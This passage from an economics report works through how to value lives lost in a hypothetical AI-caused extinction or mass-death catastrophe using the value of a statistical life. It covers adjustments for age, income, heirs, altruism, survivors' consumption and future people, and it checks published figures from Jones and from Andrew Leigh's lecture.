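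Part of the reduction also comes from how Robinson and colleagues position the curve. They give the full base value to a 40-year-old because workers in the wage studies averaged about 40. But an agency's VSL is an average over workers of all ages, and this curve is near its peak at 40. If the average worker has a VSL of $14.2 million, a 40-year-old's must be about $17 million. Moving the curve up to match, with each age from 18 to 62 weighted by its population, raises the extinction average from $10.6 million to $12.7 million. An analyst using DOT's figure should position the curve this way.

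After that correction, American adults have an average VSL of about $13.9 million, almost the same as the base value. Nearly all the remaining difference comes from what the analyst assumes about children. The extinction average is $12.7 million if children have the same VSL as 18-year-olds, $14.0 million if they have the base value, and $17.2 million if they have twice the base value.

The lowest of these assumptions has the least support. An 18-year-old worker has a low VSL partly because of low pay, but parents usually pay for a child's safety, and the surveys suggest they would pay more for it than for their own. Robinson and colleagues applied the 18-year-old's value to all younger children in an analysis of Covid-19, where this hardly affected the result because so few children died. In an extinction, it affects more than a fifth of the victims.

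Using Aldy and Viscusi's unadjusted curve, which falls much more steeply after middle age, also lowers the Covid-19 average more than the extinction average. With the average worker valued at $14.2 million, the Covid-19 average falls from $13.3 million to about $7.4 million, while the extinction average falls from $12.7 million to about $11.2 million.

For the running example, the uniform VSL remains the best main estimate, giving a total of $4.8 trillion. The other totals in the table, from $3.6 trillion to $5.9 trillion, all fall within the range of $2.8 trillion to $6.8 trillion given by DOT's low and high values. Adjusting for age is therefore worth testing in an extinction scenario, but the uncertainty in the base value matters more.

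### A country with a young population

Age adjustments are larger in a country with many children. Suppose, in round numbers, that 45 percent of people in a hypothetical country are under 15, 33 percent are 15–34, 15 percent are 35–54, 6 percent are 55–74 and 1 percent are older, and that half are under 18. The next table gives the average value of a death in an extinction as a percentage of each country's own base VSL, after any adjustment for income.

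| Pattern | United States | Young country |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform VSL | 100% | 100% |
| Life-year pattern, 3 percent discounting | 94% | 113% |
| Rise and fall, base value at age 40 | 75% | 65% |
| Rise and fall, base value for the average worker | 90% | 78% |
| Uniform VSL, doubled for children | 122% | 150% |

The life-year pattern lowers the average in the United States but raises it in the young country. Without discounting, it would raise the young country's average by roughly 40 percent, because children's distant years would count in full. About 30 percent of the world's people are under 18, so doubling children's value would raise the uniform global total in the running example from $116 trillion to about $151 trillion.

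The table assumes that the VSL changes with age in the same way in both countries, although people in poorer countries have shorter lives. This probably matters little for the life-year pattern, because a newborn in either country has about 2.1 times as many years left as a 45-year-old. Hammitt gives life expectancies of 77 years at birth and 36 at age 45 in the United States, and 63 and 30 in Ethiopia.

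The rise-and-fall pattern is harder to apply to other countries. Hammitt asks whether a VSL that peaks at about 45 in the United States should also peak at 45 in Ethiopia, or at 37, when Ethiopians have as many years left to live as Americans do at 45. Moving the peak eight years earlier would raise the young country's figure from 65 percent to about 70 percent. Nobody knows which age is right, and the ratio between children's and adults' values may also differ between countries.

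### Catastrophes that spare some ages

Age matters again when a catastrophe spares some groups. An AI-engineered pathogen could be much deadlier to old people or to children. A collapse of electricity and medical supplies would first threaten people who depend on regular treatment, many of them old.

But a disaster that kills most of a population must also kill many younger people. People aged 85 and over made up a third of early Covid-19 deaths but only 2 percent of Americans. A disease with the same age distribution of deaths would have killed everyone in that age group by the time it had killed about 6 percent of the population. Any further deaths would be among younger people.

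The same reasoning limits the life-year adjustment for the catastrophe that Shulman and Thornley consider, in which at least 5/9 of Americans die. If exactly 5/9 died and the victims were the oldest Americans, the average value of a death would be about $10.5 million, which is 26 percent below the uniform VSL. If they were the youngest, it would be about $16.5 million, or 16 percent above. The average for a real catastrophe of this size would fall between these two values.

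These narrow limits don't apply to smaller catastrophes, so the pattern can change which action looks better. Suppose two actions cost the same, and each lowers the probability of a different pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. The first pandemic would kill 10 million Americans aged 75 and over, and the second would kill 6 million Americans under 15.

| Pattern | Preventing 10,000 expected deaths at 75 and over | Preventing 6,000 expected deaths under 15 |
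|---|---|---|
| Uniform VSL | $142 billion | $85 billion |
| Life-year pattern, 3 percent discounting | $43 billion | $108 billion |
| Rise and fall, $14.2 million at age 40 | $109 billion | $43 billion |
| Uniform VSL, doubled for children | $142 billion | $170 billion |

The uniform VSL and the rise-and-fall pattern favour protecting the older group, while the life-year pattern and the doubled value favour protecting the children. Wage studies cover neither group, so the evidence cannot settle the choice. An analyst comparing these actions should report expected deaths by age alongside the dollar totals, so that a decision-maker can see that the ranking depends on the weight given to age.

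## What changes when everyone dies at once

Researchers measure the VSL in situations where one person may die while everyone else lives on. When a worker dies on the job, the family inherits any savings, and the family, the employer and the country continue. An extinction would end all of them. Some of these differences raise the value of preventing a death and others lower it, and those that analysts can estimate are mostly small compared with the uncertainty in DOT's figure. The large exception is the loss of everyone who would have been born later, which a VSL leaves out.

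### Heirs and dependants

The standard expression for the VSL allows for what happens to a person's money after death. Andersson and Treich (2009), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, and Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, both use it:

VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) ÷ ((1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w))

Here w is the person's wealth, p is their risk of dying, u(w) is the utility of living with that wealth, and v(w) is the utility of leaving it to heirs. The numerator is the utility the person loses by dying. The denominator is the expected utility of one more dollar, which adds u′(w) if the person lives and v′(w) if they die.

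If no heirs survive, money left behind is useless. The utility of dying with wealth falls to that of dying with nothing to leave, and v′ falls to zero. The numerator grows and the denominator shrinks, so the VSL rises. When p is small, the denominator barely changes, so the VSL rises by roughly what the bequest was worth to the person.

Losing the chance to leave money to heirs usually raises the VSL by only a small amount. Suppose someone would leave $500,000 and values each dollar left to heirs half as much as a dollar to spend. The bequest is worth about $250,000 to them, so losing it raises a VSL of $14.2 million by less than 2 percent.

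The expression also implies, oddly, that people who care more about their heirs have a lower VSL, because they lose less by dying. *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* lists a "strong negative connection with altruism" among the measure's bad features. In an extinction this effect disappears, because no one has surviving heirs to leave money to.

Insurance also stops working in a catastrophe that kills everyone. Breyer and Felder (2005) point out that the dead-anyway effect, which makes people at high risk of death willing to pay more for safety, assumes there are no annuities or life insurance. An annuity pays survivors with the money of customers who die, so someone at high risk can get more from their savings while alive. It can't do this if all the customers die at once, so the dead-anyway effect would still apply.

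Dependants have the opposite effect. Parents may pay more for their own safety because they don't want to leave young children without support. If the children would die in the same catastrophe, that reason disappears and the parents' VSL falls. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to compare it with the value of lost bequests, so the best choice is to leave the base value unchanged.

### Paying for other people's safety

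Most parents would also pay to stop their children from dying, and many people would pay something to protect friends or strangers. Adding these amounts to what people would pay to protect themselves can make a bad policy look good.

Suppose a $250 programme would make two neighbours, Ann and Ben, safer, and they would split the cost equally. Each would pay at most $100 for their own safety and $40 for the other's. Counting only what they would pay for their own safety gives a benefit of $200, so the programme fails a cost-benefit test. Adding what they would pay for each other's safety raises the benefit to $280, so it passes.

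Whether the programme should pass depends on what Ann and Ben care about. Suppose Ann cares about Ben's wellbeing as he judges it. He pays $125 for safety worth $100 to him, and so does she, so each is $25 worse off and also sorry about the other's loss. The extra $40 included Ben's safety but not what he pays for it. If Ann cares only about Ben's safety and not about his money, she gets $140 of benefit for $125. The same is true of Ben, so the programme makes both better off by their own standards.

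In a cost-benefit analysis, people who respect each other's preferences should have the same VSL as people who care only about themselves. This general result comes from *When is a Man's Life Worth More Than His Human Capital?* (Bergstrom, 1982), as explained in *Benevolence and the value of road safety* (Andersson and Lindberg, 2008). *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) found that an analyst should add the full amount people would pay for others' safety only if those people care about nothing else that affects the others' wellbeing.

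People may also care somewhat about both the safety and the wealth of others. Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extended the analysis to more kinds of concern, and Long, in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, uses the resulting multiplier for the VSL. The multiplier is above 1 if people care more about others' safety and below 1 if they care more about others' wealth, so ignoring altruism could make a VSL either too low or too high.

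Andersson and Lindberg tried to find out which kind of concern people have. In 1998 they sent a survey to 1,950 people in the Swedish city of Örebro, and 55 percent replied. They asked some respondents whether they would rent an imaginary device that removed their own risk of death or severe injury in the city's traffic. They asked others about renting one for a child, their household, or a relative or friend, or about paying for a public programme that removed the risk for everyone.

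Respondents were willing to pay for the safety of children, relatives and friends. Those who would rent a device for a relative or friend could instead buy that person a voucher of the same price to spend on anything. They accepted the voucher only at the lower prices, which suggests they cared more about the other person's safety than about their wealth. People who care specifically about others' safety should pay more for a programme that protects everyone than for a device that protects only themselves, but respondents would pay significantly less for the programme. These results don't support a particular multiplier.

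A global total for the running example already includes a value for each person's life, so the main estimate should add nothing for people's concern for one another. But a national total leaves out what foreigners would pay for their own safety, so an analyst can add what Americans would pay to protect them without counting anyone's safety twice, as long as the foreigners don't share the cost. This addition would matter only if Americans would pay a lot. Raising the US total by 10 percent would require every American to be willing to pay $1,420 over the decade to protect foreigners.

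### When some people survive

Martin and Pindyck study catastrophes that kill some people and leave others alive. They ask what share of its annual consumption society would permanently give up to eliminate major pandemics. In their model, each pandemic kills people at random and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. They base this on the flu of 1918–19, which killed about 4 to 5 percent of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on output.

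They set the VSL at 7 times lifetime consumption, because published estimates range from 3 to 10 times. The average American consumed about $41,000 in 2017, or roughly $1.6 million over 40 years, which gives a VSL of about $11.2 million. They then work out how far a living person's consumption would have to fall to be as bad as dying:

share of consumption left = [1 + s × (η − 1)]^(1 ÷ (1 − η))

In this formula, s is the multiple of 7 and η is relative risk aversion. If η is 2, the share of consumption left is 1/8, so a death is as bad as a permanent 88 percent fall in one person's consumption.

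Replacing s in the same formula with s times the share of people killed gives the fall in everyone's consumption that would be as bad as the whole catastrophe. If 5 percent of people die and η is 2, for example, the share of consumption left is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.35), or 74 percent, a fall of 26 percent. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to catastrophes much larger than the pandemics it was designed for.

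| Share of people killed | Equivalent fall in everyone's consumption, η = 2 | Equivalent fall, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 5/9 | 80% | 57% |
| 100% | 88% | 64% |

The equivalent fall rises slowly at the bottom of the table because each further cut hurts more when people are already poor, not because killing everyone is only slightly worse than killing 5/9 of people. Martin and Pindyck also infer the loss from ordinary VSLs, which assume that somebody inherits the dead person's wealth. That assumption fails in the extinction row, where no heirs are left.

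The conversion is also doubtful for survivors of a ruined world. With an η of 3, which Martin and Pindyck use for their main results, the formula makes death as bad as a 74 percent fall in consumption. This implies that someone living on a quarter of their normal consumption would be slightly worse off than dead. But Martin and Pindyck write that, for most people, such a life is "far preferable to death."

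In their cautious case, pandemics occur every 50 years on average, with an average death rate of 4 percent, and society would give up about 10 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate them. In a second case, where pandemics are twice as frequent and recessions are also more damaging, it would give up 18 percent. Lowering the VSL from 7 to 3 times lifetime consumption roughly halves both figures.

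The 10 percent is lower than a VSL of $11.2 million implies. The model values each death at 7 times lifetime wealth, but because it discounts future consumption, that wealth is worth about 20 years of consumption instead of 40. Each death therefore counts for about $5.8 million. Using the full $11.2 million in the same formula raises the answer to about 17 percent.

About a third of the 10 percent comes from the model's separate risk of severe recessions. People who may become poorer have more reason to avoid other disasters. As a result, the amounts people would pay to avoid different disasters can't be added together. In the cautious case, eliminating pandemics alone is worth about 10 percent of consumption and eliminating recessions alone about 23 percent, but the formula gives only about 29 percent for eliminating both. An analyst who valued protection against AI, pandemics and economic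 collapse separately and then added the results would overstate the total.

An AI catastrophe that killed billions would probably reduce survivors' consumption. If power, trade and farming broke down, survivors would lose much of what they had, and life afterwards would be worth less to them. The next table shows the estimated value, before the catastrophe, of keeping one more person alive through it. The estimates start from DOT's $14.2 million, spread over 40 years, and assume the fall in consumption is permanent.

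| Survivors' consumption | Value per life saved, relative risk aversion of 1 | Value per life saved, relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |
| Half of normal | $12.6 million | $12.0 million |
| A quarter of normal | $11.1 million | $7.5 million |

A shelter that keeps someone alive on a quarter of normal consumption is therefore worth less than $14.2 million per life saved. Preventing the catastrophe is worth more than the value of the deaths it averts, because it also spares each survivor a loss of $3.1 million to $6.7 million.

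Suppose a catastrophe would kill 5/9 of Americans and leave the rest with a quarter of their normal consumption. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $2.7 trillion for reducing expected deaths and another $0.5 trillion to $1.0 trillion for reducing survivors' expected losses. The total is $3.2 trillion to $3.7 trillion, compared with $4.8 trillion for the same reduction in the risk of extinction. Survivors' own losses can raise the total above the extinction figure only if life after the catastrophe would be worse than death. An analyst who gets a higher total without that assumption has probably counted something twice.

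Smaller catastrophes could even raise survivors' consumption. Some economists assume that the living inherit the wealth of the dead and consume more. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that others might expect a shortage of workers to lower consumption. The analyst should therefore estimate how survivors' consumption would change in each scenario instead of assuming a loss.

The usual double count is to add the output that the dead would have produced to the VSL. Most of what people earn pays for their own consumption, and u(w), the utility of being alive, already includes the enjoyment of that consumption. The average American produces about $86,000 a year, or $3.4 million over 40 years. Adding this to the $14.2 million VSL would raise the US total in the running example by about $1.2 trillion, or 24 percent. Economists once valued a life at the person's future earnings alone, which they called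 human capital. Bergstrom showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the VSL is higher than this amount.

Lost output is a further loss only to the extent that other people would have consumed it. For example, if a worker would have paid more in tax than they received in public services, the survivors lose the difference. An extinction leaves no survivors, so nothing should be added for lost output.

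### The manner of death

Shulman and Thornley suggest that preventing a death in a catastrophe may be worth more than preventing a traffic death. They note that EPA in 2010 and the UK Treasury in 2003 each recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. They think the same reasoning applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. They don't mention deaths caused by AI, but their argument would clearly cover those from an AI-engineered virus.

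People may well pay extra to avoid a long and painful death. But the wage studies behind DOT's figure deal mostly with sudden accidents, so they cannot measure this premium, and estimates of it have to come from surveys. Agencies have also been slow to apply such a premium. EPA's 2014 guidance, which Martin and Pindyck quote, recommends a single central VSL for "all programs and policies", and DOT uses one value for every type of risk.

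Part of a cancer premium pays for avoiding the illness, since patients can be ill for years before they die. But in an AI catastrophe, a virus might kill within days, or a superintelligence might kill everyone with little warning. If these deaths were no worse than a fatal accident at work, the comparison with cancer would not justify a premium. A premium would be easier to justify for starvation after a collapse of farming.

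An illustrative 50 percent premium would raise the VSL to $21.3 million and the US total in the running example to $7.2 trillion, more than the total from DOT's high value. An analyst who includes a premium should therefore show it separately and say what kind of death it assumes. Society may also be willing to pay extra to avoid many deaths at once, but that would be another premium, which no individual VSL contains.

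### People who would have been born later

A total built from a VSL leaves out everyone not yet born. This matters little for most policies, because the rest of society goes on having children, but it matters much more in an extinction. By VSL alone, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people is 99 percent as bad as one that kills everyone, even if the survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

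Jones shows how large the omission could be. In one variant of his model of AI safety spending, he adds one future person for each person now alive. He values each future person at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead. This triples the value at stake in an extinction and raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

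Those percentages have the same problem with units as Jones's other results, so they fit an extinction risk of about 10 percent, not his stated 1 percent. Comparing them is still useful. Tripling the value less than triples the spending, because each further dollar takes away more enjoyment and removes less risk. In his simulation, tripling the value raises average spending from 8.1 to 18.4 percent of GDP and lowers the share of runs in which the best amount to spend is zero from 33 to 15 percent.

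In the running example, the same weight adds two lives' worth of value for each American, which raises the US total from $4.8 trillion to about $14.5 trillion. Switching from one US agency's base value to another changes the total by less. Jones calls this degree of concern for future people modest, and counting more of them would raise the total further.

How much weight to give future people is a moral question that wage studies and surveys of personal risk can't settle. Martin and Pindyck know of no consensus on the social value of more or fewer people. Someone who thinks that nobody is harmed by never being born can set the weight at zero, while someone who counts every possible future life equally may find that future people outweigh everyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley warn that governments could not keep public support for a policy that counted future lives equally, because it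 would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. They propose that governments pay for long-term protection, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, to the extent that living people are willing to fund it. An analyst could add that willingness to pay to a VSL total without double counting, provided people are paying for humanity's future and not for their own safety.

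## A complete calculation, and how to check someone else's

The table below combines the choices for the running example, in which an action lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Every row starts from the U.S. Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, and leaves out people not yet born. The rows that adjust for income use the simplified world of four income groups, with incomes at purchasing power parity (PPP), so their totals are in international dollars.

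| Whose deaths, at what value | Counted by | Expected deaths avoided | Average value per death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US only | Life | 340,000 | $14.2 million | $4.8 trillion |
| US only | Life-year | 340,000 | $15.3 million | $5.2 trillion |
| World, uniform value | Life | 8.2 million | $14.2 million | $116 trillion |
| World, uniform value | Life-year | 8.2 million | $15.6 million | $128 trillion |
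| World, elasticity 1.0 | Life | 8.2 million | $4.0 million | $33 trillion |
| World, elasticity 1.0 | Life-year | 8.2 million | $4.4 million | $36 trillion |
| World, elasticity 1.5 | Life | 8.2 million | $2.6 million | $21 trillion |
| World, elasticity 1.5 | Life-year | 8.2 million | $2.9 million | $24 trillion |

The second row multiplies deaths by the average American's remaining years and the undiscounted value of a year:

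340,000 × 43 × $355,000 ≈ $5.2 trillion

The last row takes more steps. Each income group's VSL is a fraction of the American one, and the average of those fractions, weighted by population, is:

0.2 × 0.7^1.5 + 0.3 × 0.3^1.5 + 0.4 × 0.12^1.5 + 0.1 × 0.03^1.5 ≈ 0.184

So the average VSL is 0.184 × $14.2 million, or about $2.61 million. Dividing by 40 years gives about $65,000 per life-year, and multiplying by 44 remaining years gives $2.87 million per death. For 8.2 million deaths, the total is $23.5 trillion. This assumes that people in every income group have 44 years left on average. A full calculation would use each country's life table instead.

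The four groups are invented, but we can check their average income against real data. The World Inequality Database's *global inequality update 2024 technical note* (2024) puts average income in 2023 at about €12,800 worldwide and €42,300 in North America and Oceania, at PPP, so the world average is about 30 percent of the regional one. The United States is richer than the rest of its region, so the 28 percent in the simplified world looks about right.

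### Which choices move the total most

The next table starts from the income-adjusted world total of $33 trillion and changes one choice at a time. The age row uses the US totals, because the report has no age calculation for the whole world.

| Choice | Totals | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Count only Americans, or everyone | $4.8 trillion or $33 trillion | 6.8 |
| Adjust values for income, or give everyone the American value | $33 trillion or $116 trillion | 3.6 |
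| Leave out future people, or add one per living person at twice the value | $33 trillion or $98 trillion | 3.0 |
| DOT's low or high base value | $19 trillion or $46 trillion | 2.5 |
| Market exchange rates, or PPP | $18 trillion or $33 trillion | 1.8 |
| Lowest or highest age pattern (US only) | $3.6 trillion or $5.9 trillion | 1.6 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 or 1.0 | $21 trillion or $33 trillion | 1.5 |
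| Lives or life-years | $33 trillion or $36 trillion | 1.1 |
| Correct for the size of the risk, or not | $32 trillion or $33 trillion | 1.03 |

The top three rows are about whose lives count and for how much, which better wage studies would not settle. The elasticity ranks low partly because it least affects rich countries, which account for half the total. It would rank higher if an elasticity of 0.5 were credible for the whole world, since that gives $57 trillion.

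A US agency following current guidance has fewer choices to make. It counts only Americans, so it doesn't have to choose an elasticity or exchange rates. Combining DOT's low value with the lowest age pattern gives $2.1 trillion, and combining its high value with the highest age pattern gives $8.4 trillion. These estimates differ by a factor of four only because both choices are low in the first and high in the second.

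A tenfold disagreement about the fall in probability changes the total tenfold. If the action lowers the probability by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the US total is $0.48 trillion instead of $4.8 trillion. No single row in the table changes the total that much, and it takes at least two of the larger rows together to change it more. For example, counting everyone's deaths at the American value, instead of only American deaths, multiplies the total by 24.

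Disagreements of this size are normal. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, relays estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that run from zero to 20 percent or more. Leigh also describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. By his account, 41 to 51 percent of them gave more than 10 percent. (The 51 percent must include people who answered exactly 10, or the median for that question would be above 10.)

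An action that removes a fiftieth of the risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points if the risk is 5 percent and by 0.01 points if it is 0.5 percent. Estimates of the fraction removed can also differ tenfold. An analyst would do better to spend extra time estimating the probability than choosing between DOT's figure and EPA's.

### A catastrophe that kills 5 billion people

Now suppose the catastrophe would kill 5 billion people and leave 3.2 billion alive. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points avoids 5 million expected deaths, wherever they would occur.

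In the first case, the deaths are spread evenly, so 61 percent of each country's population dies. In the second, the richest fifth of the world's people survive and 76 percent of everyone else dies. The catastrophe in the second case would have to reach well beyond the poorest countries, because too few people live there to account for all the deaths. According to Business Insider India, middle-income countries had six billion people at the end of 2023, three-quarters of humanity.

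| How the analyst values deaths | Spread evenly | Richest fifth survives |
|---|---|---|
| US only | $2.9 trillion | $0 |
| World, uniform value | $71 trillion | $71 trillion |
| World, elasticity 1.0 | $20 trillion | $12.5 trillion |
| World, elasticity 1.5 | $13 trillion | $5.9 trillion |

If every life has the same value, the total doesn't depend on who dies. Moving the deaths to poorer countries lowers the total by 37 percent with an elasticity of 1.0 and by 55 percent with an elasticity of 1.5. This effect is limited because 5 billion people are most of the world's population. At an elasticity of 1.0, the total is $9.8 trillion if the poorest 5 billion people die and about $28 trillion if the richest 5 billion do, and any other distribution of the deaths between the groups gives a total within that range.

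The zero for the United States is correct as a count of deaths, since no Americans die in this scenario, but it badly understates what Americans stand to lose. A world that had lost 5 billion people would have little trade left, and Americans would be much poorer. If their consumption halved permanently, each American would lose the equivalent of $1.6 million to $2.2 million on the earlier estimates. A 0.1-percentage-point fall in the probability of the catastrophe would then be worth between $0.5 trillion and about $0.75 trillion to Americans.

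### Adjustments that collide

Each adjustment in this report is defensible alone, but some of them correct for the same thing. An analyst who applies two that overlap will correct for it twice.

The easiest to miss involves the date. Suppose an analyst counts only Americans alive today and expects the catastrophe at the end of the decade, when they will have about 33 years left each:

340,000 × 33 × $355,000 ≈ $4.0 trillion

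Suppose the analyst has also copied Jones's 25 percent cut for a catastrophe ten years away. That lowers the VSL to $10.65 million. Dividing by 40 years gives $266,000 per life-year, and the total becomes:

340,000 × 33 × $266,000 ≈ $3.0 trillion

This calculation adjusts for the lost decade twice, once in the value of a year and once in the number of years. Counting years from the same date in both steps avoids this. A 40-year-old will have 30 years left when the catastrophe strikes, and $10.65 million ÷ 30 is again $355,000.

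A calculation can similarly apply two premiums to children's lives. A constant value per life-year already values the death of a child under 15 at $24 million. Doubling that because parents pay more for their children's safety gives $48 million, or 3.4 times the adult VSL, which is above the highest ratio in the surveys of parents, 2.9.

Applying equity weights to only the costs or only the benefits can give the wrong result. For example, the earlier action costing 50 trillion international dollars passes only if the analyst weights the benefit but not the cost. It fails if the analyst weights both or neither.

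### What to report

An analyst should publish enough information for a reader to recalculate the total. The table lists that information and gives the values for the running example.

| Item | US total | World total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value and price year | DOT, $14.2 million, 2025 dollars | The same |
| Fall in probability | 0.1 percentage points over ten years (assumed) | The same |
| Population | 340 million residents | 8.2 billion |
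| Share killed | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Elasticity | Not needed | 1.0, with 1.5 as a test |
| Income measure | Not needed | Output per person at PPP |
| Age rule | Same VSL at every age | Same VSL at every age |
| Discounting | None | None |
| Low result | $2.8 trillion (DOT's low value) | $12 trillion (DOT's low value, elasticity 1.5) |
| Central result | $4.8 trillion | $33 trillion |
| High result | $6.8 trillion (DOT's high value) | $46 trillion (DOT's high value, elasticity 1.0) |

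The world results are in international dollars, and the report should say so next to the number, not in a footnote. It should also say whether the people who pay the cost are the same people whose deaths it counts.

The low and high results hold the fall in probability fixed, so they leave out the largest uncertainty. It helps to add the fall at which the action would break even:

break-even fall = cost ÷ (population × share killed × VSL)

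An action that cost $100 billion would break even for Americans if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.002 percentage points, or about 1 in 48,000. Readers who distrust every published probability can still judge whether the action would lower it by at least that much.

### Checking a public figure

Leigh's lecture is good practice because he is a careful economist, yet the numbers are hard to rebuild. He gave it at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026 to persuade economists to take extinction seriously, and he says he is not advocating any single policy. Two of his claims use the VSL. The first is that Jones's model supports spending "above 8 per cent of GDP" on AI risk in its "baseline selfish calibration". The second is that combining the VSL with the current global population and even a modest probability of catastrophe implies a very large willingness to pay.

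The 8 percent figure is the mean of Jones's 10 million simulations, rounded from 8.1 percent. When he sets every parameter to its central value, the answer is 15.8 percent. Leigh's mistake is easy to make because Jones labels the column of simulation results "selfish baseline", and his conclusion describes the central values before giving the answer as more than 8 percent. That is literally true, since 15.8 is more than 8, but anyone who reads only the conclusion will attach the number to the wrong calculation. Jones's January 2025 draft contains the same passage.

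The mean also doesn't show how the results are distributed. The best amount to spend is zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of them, so fewer than 2 in 100 fall in between. In the simulations where it is worth spending anything, the best amount averages about 12 percent of GDP. If anything, Leigh is too cautious. He says that "some calibrations" justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year, but Jones, in the abstract of the working paper Leigh cites, claims that most do.

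The result also depends on the assumed extinction risk, which the simulations behind the 8 percent figure draw from between 0 and 2 percent. The survey medians that Leigh quotes later in the lecture, 5 and 10 percent, are both above that range. When Jones sets the upper limit at 10 percent, the mean rises to 20.7 percent of GDP.

All of these percentages contain the unit error described earlier. Correcting it while keeping Jones's other central values makes Leigh's figure, by coincidence, about right for a 5 percent risk, the lower of the survey's medians.

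The calibration uses US figures. It values a life at the $10 million that US agencies use, sets consumption at $56,000 per person, and sets population and income to 1, so no other country appears in the model. Lashkari writes the central result as about 0.16 × $86,000, where $86,000 is US output per person. StatisticsTimes' *GDP Indicators 2024* (2025) puts 2024 US GDP at $29.2 trillion, so 8.1 percent would be about $2.4 trillion a year and 15.8 percent about $4.6 trillion.

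Whether the 8 percent applies in Australia depends on which value of life is used there. A percentage of GDP calculated for one country applies in another only if the VSL is the same multiple of income in both, which means an income elasticity of 1.0. Australia's official VSL would not meet this condition. In 2015 it was $2.7 million, about a quarter of what Viscusi and Masterman got by adjusting the American value for income.

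It is harder to estimate how much risk Australian spending would remove. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. If that means American GDP, as the rest of the calibration suggests, then spending Australia's entire annual national income (about $1.8 trillion) would remove only about 4 percent of the removable risk. With 4 percent in place of 50 percent, the model's best spending for Australia acting alone is zero, even before correcting the units. Some spending could still be justified, because a small country can do something cheap that works unusually well. Leigh suggests that Australia specialise in a narrower field such as cyber, biosecurity or evaluation. The 8 percent figure, however, assumes an economy the size of America's, or a coalition with a combined economy of that size.

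At an elasticity of 1.0, the same rough test works for any country or for the world. Spending 8 percent of income for ten years costs 0.8 of a year's income per person. At DOT's value, a life is worth about 165 years' income. The spending therefore breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.8 ÷ 165, or about 0.5 percentage points. The test is whether the proposed programme could plausibly lower the probability by that much.

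Leigh does not say which VSL he would combine with the global population. Taken literally, with the American value for everyone, removing a 1 percent risk would be worth about $1,160 trillion. That is more than ten years of world output at market exchange rates, so it cannot be what humanity is willing to pay. Adjusting for income at an elasticity of 1.0 gives about $330 trillion in international dollars, or 1.65 years of world output at PPP, and the correction for large payments lowers this further. Both figures can fairly be called "very large", but only the income-adjusted one is a willingness to pay.

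The last thing to check is whether the probability and the death toll describe the same event. The Australian Treasury text defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, then quotes Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for "such a catastrophe" over the coming century. Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which some or all people could survive. Multiplying 1 in 6 by the world's population therefore counts any survivors as dead.
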